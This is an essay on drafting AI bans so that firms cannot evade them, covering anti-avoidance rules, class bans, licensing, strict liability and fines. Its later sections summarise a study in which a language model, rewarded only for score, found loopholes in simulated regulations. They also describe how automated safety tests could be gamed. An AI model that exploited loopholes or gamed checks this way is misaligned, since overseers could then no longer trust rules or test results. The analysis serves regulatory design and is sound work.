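A legislature can write an exact rule, such as a speed limit, or a broad standard, such as a duty to drive safely. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compared the costs of the two. A rule usually costs more to write, because officials have to settle the details in advance. A standard costs more to use, because everyone has to work out what it requires and a court then has to decide whether they were right.

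The cheaper choice therefore depends on the number of cases. Suppose a rule costs €10 million to write and €1,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs €1 million to write and €10,000 to apply. The rule is cheaper once there are more than 1,000 cases. There are millions of speeding cases, so a numerical speed limit makes sense. A ban on artificial general intelligence might involve a few dozen decisions a year about a handful of companies, and a regulator could afford to study each one.

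Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. This is a good reason to give an exact number to drivers who want to obey, but a weaker one when a company wants the number so that it can stop just short of it. Under a standard, which sets no exact number, the company has to stay well clear of what the law might prohibit or risk losing in court.

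In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, scholars of creative compliance, argued that rules are less predictable than they look, because nobody knows whether a rule covers a new arrangement until a court has decided. Standards also tend to turn into rules. Companies ask what a broad principle means, regulators publish guidance, and lawyers then search the guidance for gaps. Firms can also game a standard in court by exaggerating what greater caution would have cost them, since they know their own costs better than a judge does.

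### General anti-avoidance rules

Most tax law consists of exact rules, but many countries add a broader standard called a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the tax authority disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to save tax in a way the legislature did not intend. Suppose a company sells a building to its own subsidiary in December, records a loss that lowers its tax bill, and buys the building back in January. Even if each sale is legal, the authority can use the rule to disregard both and charge the tax anyway. The purpose clauses in weapons treaties work similarly.

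*The general anti-avoidance rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2024) compared companies in countries that introduced or strengthened such a rule with companies elsewhere, before and after the change. Tax avoidance fell significantly. It fell most among companies that had previously avoided the most, and among those in countries where the taxpayer has to prove its case. Both findings are encouraging for an AI ban, which would apply mainly to companies with excellent lawyers and could also put the burden of proof on the developer. MIRI's draft agreement does this by presuming that anyone who exceeds its limits is trying to build superintelligence.

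Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019), in *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance*, followed 517 Chinese companies from 2006 to 2010 and also found less avoidance after China's general anti-avoidance rule took effect on 1 January 2008. But China cut its main corporate tax rate from 33 to 25 per cent on the same day, which made avoidance less profitable, so the rule may explain only part of the fall in avoidance.

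*More Is Not Always Better*, by Koch, Rehrl and Spengel, is less favorable about the larger set of anti-avoidance measures the European Union has adopted since 2015. It concludes that the measures closed off some ways of shifting profits but seem to have raised little extra revenue compared with the complexity, compliance costs and distorted investment they caused. A government might accept those drawbacks to prevent a catastrophe, but it would still have to worry about the remaining ways to avoid the rules.

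An AI law could borrow the idea of a general anti-avoidance clause. Suppose the limit is 10^24 operations and a company trains two models with 8 × 10^23 each, then merges them. The clause would let the regulator add the two runs together unless the company could show that it had a real reason to separate them.

### Japan's unclear lines

A lawyer working in Tokyo, commenting on *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, offered Japan as a counterexample to Hernandez's claim that companies can safely go right up to the limit of tax law. According to the lawyer, Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps its lines unclear and decides for itself when a breach of the law's spirit counts as a breach of the law, whatever the text says. It also publishes answers to questions from company lawyers, but does not consider itself bound by them if somebody exploits a gap in bad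 faith. The lawyer suggested that an AI authority could likewise help companies that want to understand a ban while being ruthless with those that want to get round it.

This is one person's account, and it includes no figures. The lawyer adds that multinationals dislike the Japanese legal system, but one would expect that whether the approach works or is merely arbitrary. The lawyer concedes that such discretion could lead to corruption and instability, and credits the authority's professionalism and published answers with preventing both. A new AI regulator would not start with a reputation for professionalism. Many legal systems also require criminal laws to state clearly what they forbid, so unclear limits are easier to enforce with fines or the loss of a licence than with prison.

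Hernandez replied that, from a European position, she could not see this working without strict liability. She also objected that an unclear line in Tokyo does not deter a laboratory that has moved abroad. The lawyer answered that any global treaty needs the power to catch offshoring. That is true, and the exact thresholds that Hernandez prefers need that power just as much. A government can extend its reach somewhat by making its own companies answerable for their foreign subsidiaries, or by restricting who can use its chips in foreign data centres, as the United States did with its remote-access rule of November 2026. Neither measure helps much against a foreign company with its own supply of chips.

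### Banning a class instead of a list

When a law lists banned products one by one, manufacturers can change a product slightly and sell it legally until officials add the new version. American drug law had this problem with fentanyl, a very strong opioid, because chemists abroad kept producing variants that were not yet on the list. Prosecutors could use a 1986 law against substances "substantially similar" to banned ones, but they had to prove the similarity in each case, usually with experts testifying on both sides.

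In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily placed all fentanyl-related substances in the strictest legal category, including ones that nobody had yet made. Congress kept extending the order and made it permanent in July 2025. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that police and customs encounters with these substances had fallen by about 90 per cent, from roughly 7,000 in 2016 and 2017 to fewer than 800 in 2018 and 2019. China, where many of the substances came from, introduced its own class-wide ban in May 2019, so the fall cannot be attributed to the American ban alone.

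The class-wide ban removed the reward for small changes to the molecule, but it did not reduce deaths. Traffickers sold ordinary fentanyl instead, which was already illegal outside medicine, and American deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to about 71,000 in 2021. The ban would have looked successful if judged only by the number of new fentanyl variants. From 2019 sellers also turned to nitazenes, a family of strong opioids outside the banned class, and American officials went back to banning those one at a time.

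A ban on a class has to be broad to work, so it also covers harmless things. Scientists objected that nobody had tested most of the banned substances and that some might be inactive or useful as medicines. Researchers needed special permission to test them. An AI law that banned every system "comparable" to a dangerous one would have the same drawback, and would need a quick way to exempt the harmless ones.

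### Safety margins and several measures at once

If firms are going to cluster at a limit, lawmakers can set it below the point where the danger starts. The margin should depend on how far firms are likely to exceed what they declare. The cruisers that broke the 10,000-ton naval limit were up to 15 per cent overweight, so a government that wanted no cruiser above 10,000 tons should have asked for a limit of about 8,700 tons. This assumes that designers would not have cheated more under a tighter limit, though they might have.

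One commenter on Hernandez's post recommends the same approach for AI. Since nobody knows where the danger begins, the commenter would start with a definition that is probably too broad, then narrow it as understanding improves. Hernandez agrees that governments can't wait for a perfect definition, but warns that politicians will dismiss a ban that blocks too much useful work. A margin built into a limit on training compute would also shrink as methods improved.

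Lawmakers can make gaming more expensive by requiring companies to pass several tests, provided each test takes a different trick to fool. Suppose a company would gain €60 million by breaking the spirit of a rule, and that fooling one test costs €30 million and fooling a second costs €50 million. Gaming is profitable if the law uses either test alone, but not if the company has to pass both, because fooling both costs €80 million. But software that recognises laboratory conditions can defeat ten laboratory tests for little more than the cost of defeating one, which is why adding a road test helped with diesel cars in a way that another laboratory test on rollers would not have.

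American officials followed the same reasoning when they added a density limit for chips in 2023, but Nvidia could still keep memory speed high because neither measure covered it.

### Permission before activity

Lawmakers can replace a ban, which allows whatever its text doesn't forbid, with a licensing system that requires a regulator's approval for everything within its scope. A company then gains less from an ambiguous definition. If it is unclear whether a new training method is dangerous, the company has to wait instead of going ahead and arguing about it later.

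Thalidomide is the best-known example. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative, which was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more. The drug was still not on sale in the United States when doctors in Germany and Australia connected it with severe birth defects. About 10,000 affected children were born worldwide, only about 17 of them in the United States.

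Even those cases resulted partly from an exception. The law let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for trials, and the manufacturer had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors, with few of the records a real trial would need. Congress tightened the rules in 1962. In a licensing system, firms look for gaps in the law's scope and exemptions, so an AI law that exempted "research" would need to define research carefully.

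Another commenter on Hernandez's post proposed an extreme form of licensing, which would treat every AI system as AGI unless it is "verifiably incapable". A system could qualify if its developer had trained it only on narrow data, such as protein structures, or if a governing body had approved it. A critic replied that a similar definition of a nuclear weapon would include a glass of tap water. Somebody else then suggested that simple exemptions would clear nearly everything, such as one for any object that weighs less than a kilogram or follows a design from 1925. Equivalent exemptions for AI might cover small models and any system built to an old published design. They would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but the exemption for small models would become less safe each year as training methods improved.

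Licensing is slow and expensive for firms that comply. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) gives some examples. American government agencies took an average of 1,675 days to complete an environmental impact statement, a study the law requires before major federal projects. The extra cost of meeting quality requirements in nuclear plants came to an estimated 23 per cent of the cost of the concrete and 41 per cent of the cost of the steel. Delay matters less if a law is meant to slow something down, but a licensing office with too few experts may still approve whatever a well-prepared company sends it.

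### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company is responsible for exceeding a legal limit even if it was careful and did not mean to. Hernandez calls strict liability essential and points to existing examples. European law holds the maker of a defective product liable even if it took every possible care. Supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence under American export law, whatever the supplier intended.

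Strict liability mainly makes a breach easier to prove. A prosecutor would not need to show that a company's managers knew what a model could do, which might be impossible if the model's abilities surprised them. Another of Hernandez's commenters noted that a company can forbid something in its official policy while rewarding employees who do it. Under strict liability, the company could not use that policy as a defence.

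Strict liability does little to prevent avoidance, because a company that stays on the legal side of a threshold hasn't committed a breach. It may even make companies study the threshold more closely, since an accidental breach carries the same penalty as a deliberate one. A cautious company would leave a wider margin, while one with better lawyers might pay them to work out exactly where the threshold is.

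It also gives companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if a dangerous property brings a developer under the law, the developer has an incentive to avoid investigating or disclosing it. Ignorance would not be a defence under strict liability, but a company might still benefit from it if nobody outside the company could test the model. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making failure to test an offence in itself, and by treating a company that reports its own breach much more leniently than one that waits for a regulator to find it.

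### Regulating the company

Ball, an early critic of compute thresholds, and Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, propose choosing which companies to regulate instead of which models. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company's duties would apply to all its risky activities, not just its largest models.

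Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument is that companies change more slowly than models do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024, was better at coding and mathematics than many leading models but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's vetoed bill. OpenAI would still have been over any sensible spending limit. A spending limit also avoids many disputes about what counts as training compute, such as whether a developer should count a run that failed and had to restart, or whether a smaller model inherits a regulated model's status if it is trained using a design the regulated model invented. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that each question has several reasonable answers, and that companies would prefer whichever one kept their models below the compute limit.

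Some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a rival country steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. It might also run dozens of models together, each too small for the law to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, which American law often regulates as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure in one part of the business can make the rest unsafe. Drugs, by contrast, rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

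A spending limit is still a threshold, so companies could try to game it. A company with a $1.5 billion research budget could split into two companies with $750 million each, so the law would have to count related companies together, as California's SB 53 does with revenue. Accountants could also reclassify research as product development or customer support, much as British officials moved spending from one category to another. But a company that spends $10 billion a year could hardly reclassify nine-tenths of its research, and it would fall behind its competitors if it actually cut that much. Companies just above a spending limit can probably game it most easily.

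For a ban, the larger weakness of company-based regulation is that it leaves out small developers. Most of them pose little danger, and exempting them saves money for everyone. But a small company with a stolen model or a much more efficient method could still cause the kind of harm that takes only one breach. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that limits on models and uses still have some role. Company-based regulation identifies which companies inspectors should watch, but the law must also define what is prohibited for everyone.

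### What a fine has to exceed

A company that thinks only about money will break a rule if the expected profit is larger than the expected penalty. Suppose a breach would earn €100 million, and a regulator has a 20 per cent chance of discovering it and imposing a €400 million fine. The expected fine is 0.2 × 400, or €80 million, so the company gains €20 million on average. To make the breach unprofitable, the fine would have to exceed €500 million (100 ÷ 0.2), or the chance of discovery would have to exceed 25 per cent (100 ÷ 400). If the regulator took back the €100 million profit as well as imposing the €400 million fine, the company would lose €500 million when caught, and the breach would break even on average.

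The EU's AI Act sets its maximum fines as a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the share is higher in every category.

| Breach of the AI Act | Maximum fine | Maximum at €10 billion turnover | Expected cost with a 20% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €700 million | €140 million |
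| Most other duties, including those for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | €300 million | €60 million |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €100 million | €20 million |

Only the fine for prohibited practices would deter a breach worth €100 million, and only if the regulator imposed the maximum. Hernandez writes that data protection officers in Europe commonly reach the same conclusion about privacy law, because a large company can easily weigh the fine against the profit.

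Raising fines adds deterrence only up to the amount a company can pay. Suppose a company worth €500 billion expects a banned system to earn it €1 trillion. With a 20 per cent chance of discovery, deterring the company would take a fine of more than €5 trillion, ten times what it is worth. Taking everything it owns would give an expected penalty of only €100 billion.

A fine imposed afterward can't deter a violation that destroys the government or kills everyone, because nobody would be left to collect it. The law therefore has to punish the preparations, such as gathering undeclared chips or starting an unapproved training run, while inspectors can still stop them. The companies that most need deterring are the ones that don't believe in the danger, because a developer that expected its system to kill everyone would already have a reason not to build it.

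Increasing the chance of early discovery is worth more than increasing the fine. Doubling either doubles the expected penalty, but early discovery can also prevent the harm. Governments can pay and protect employees who report violations. They can also threaten individuals as well as companies, since a manager can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. One of Hernandez's commenters proposes disbarring lawyers who help a dangerous company exploit technicalities, although this could make lawyers afraid to give honest companies ordinary advice.

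### A language model that looks for loopholes

Finding a good loophole has usually required an expensive lawyer. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model rewarded only for getting a high score would find loopholes. They built 72 simulated settings, each with rules and a way to earn points. For 32 settings, they took real regulations with known loopholes and removed the amendments that had later closed them. The other 40 used invented rules with planted loopholes, half in realistic settings and half in fictional worlds.

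The model being trained was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It read the rules and the scoring system and wrote a plan, without being told to look for loopholes. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, translated the plan into actions, worked out what would happen and awarded points. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the experiment added a patch to the rules and Qwen tried again.

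In the real regulations, the trained model rediscovered an average of 61.25 per cent of the loopholes that authorities had later closed. In one setting, a traveller earns points for reaching a destination cheaply. The model suggested buying a ticket for a longer journey that stops in the intended city and getting off there, since such tickets sometimes cost less. It also advised taking only hand luggage, because the airline would send checked bags to the final destination.

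Training added less than that figure suggests. When Liu and colleagues asked the model for many plans without training it first, the plans covered 53.75 per cent of the same loopholes. In the fictional worlds, this simpler method did better than training, with 60.6 per cent against 52.1 per cent. Most of the ability was therefore already in the model. The real loopholes are public, so the model may have learned about some of them beforehand, but that can't explain its success with invented rules.

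The researchers multiplied the penalties in the scoring system by as much as 20, which delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the model found. One likely reason is that penalties apply to breaches, and many of these plans involve no breach.

When the researchers extended the contest from 10 rounds to 100 in five settings, the model kept finding new loopholes until the end despite the patches, although its scores usually peaked early. Its later plans often reused the same basic trick, reworded to fit the latest patch. Many patches had banned the visible form of a trick without removing what made it profitable, as Congress did when it listed the features of assault weapons.

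These results come from a very simplified society. Gemini 3 Flash decided both what happened in the simulation and whether a plan matched a real loophole. Its decisions about matches agreed with human judgements in 93 of 100 cases, but no court considered whether any plan was legal, and no regulator investigated one. The matching may also be too loose. One plan for the cheap flight counted as a match for nine of ten separate amendments, partly because it listed many familiar travel tips. Liu and colleagues describe their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measurement of economic damage. On the other hand, the study did not test the much stronger models that exist.

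### Testing drafts and automating compliance

Liu and colleagues suggest that legislators could run the same kind of search on a draft law and have human experts check the results. This would cost less than waiting for companies to exploit the loopholes, but a tool this good would still miss many of them. If a draft has ten loopholes and the tool has an independent 61.25 per cent chance of finding each, it will miss about four on average, and the chance of finding all ten is less than 1 per cent. Even with a 95 per cent chance of finding each, the chance of finding all ten is about 60 per cent.

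The loopholes a government misses would often be the hardest to find, so companies with similar tools would miss many of them too. But the government tests its draft once, with the models available that year, while companies can examine the finished law every year with better ones. Legislators can respond by letting a regulator amend the details quickly and by adding a general anti-avoidance clause for whatever the search missed. Even then, the American government needed a year to close the gap that Nvidia had used within about a month.

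AI could also make compliance cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier expect future systems to run safety tests, write reports, watch for incidents and answer regulators' questions at low cost. They propose that some AI laws should take effect only once this is possible. In their example, a law restricting the export of certain dangerous models would take effect one month after the government found a suitable automated test. The test would have to miss no more than 1 per cent of the models it should catch, wrongly flag no more than 1 per cent of the others, and cost no more than $10,000 per model.

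Cheaper compliance would weaken one motive for avoidance. In the model of firms near a size limit, cutting the burden by three quarters halves the range of firms that find it worthwhile to shrink. But software cannot shorten a mandatory waiting period, and lower compliance costs do not remove the motive of a company that wants to build what a ban forbids. O'Keefe and Frazier also acknowledge that the dangerous ability might arrive before the automated test does, which is a serious objection when a single breach is enough to cause the harm.

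The automated test would itself become a target. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that companies using an approved system properly could face fewer inspections or be presumed to have complied, so a pass would be valuable. If a test misses 1 per cent of dangerous models and a developer submits 100 versions of one, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny the protection to companies that knowingly manipulate the system, but a developer can usually give an innocent reason for making another version.

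Instant guidance has a similar weakness. O'Keefe and Frazier imagine a company's AI asking a regulator's AI whether a plan is legal and getting an almost immediate answer. This would save an honest company months, but a dishonest one could ask about a thousand slightly different plans and use the answers to work out where the legal limit lies. No lawyer could do this by writing to the tax office in Tokyo. A regulator could cap the number of questions and submissions, keep part of each test secret, and have human staff examine any company that keeps asking about the same limit.
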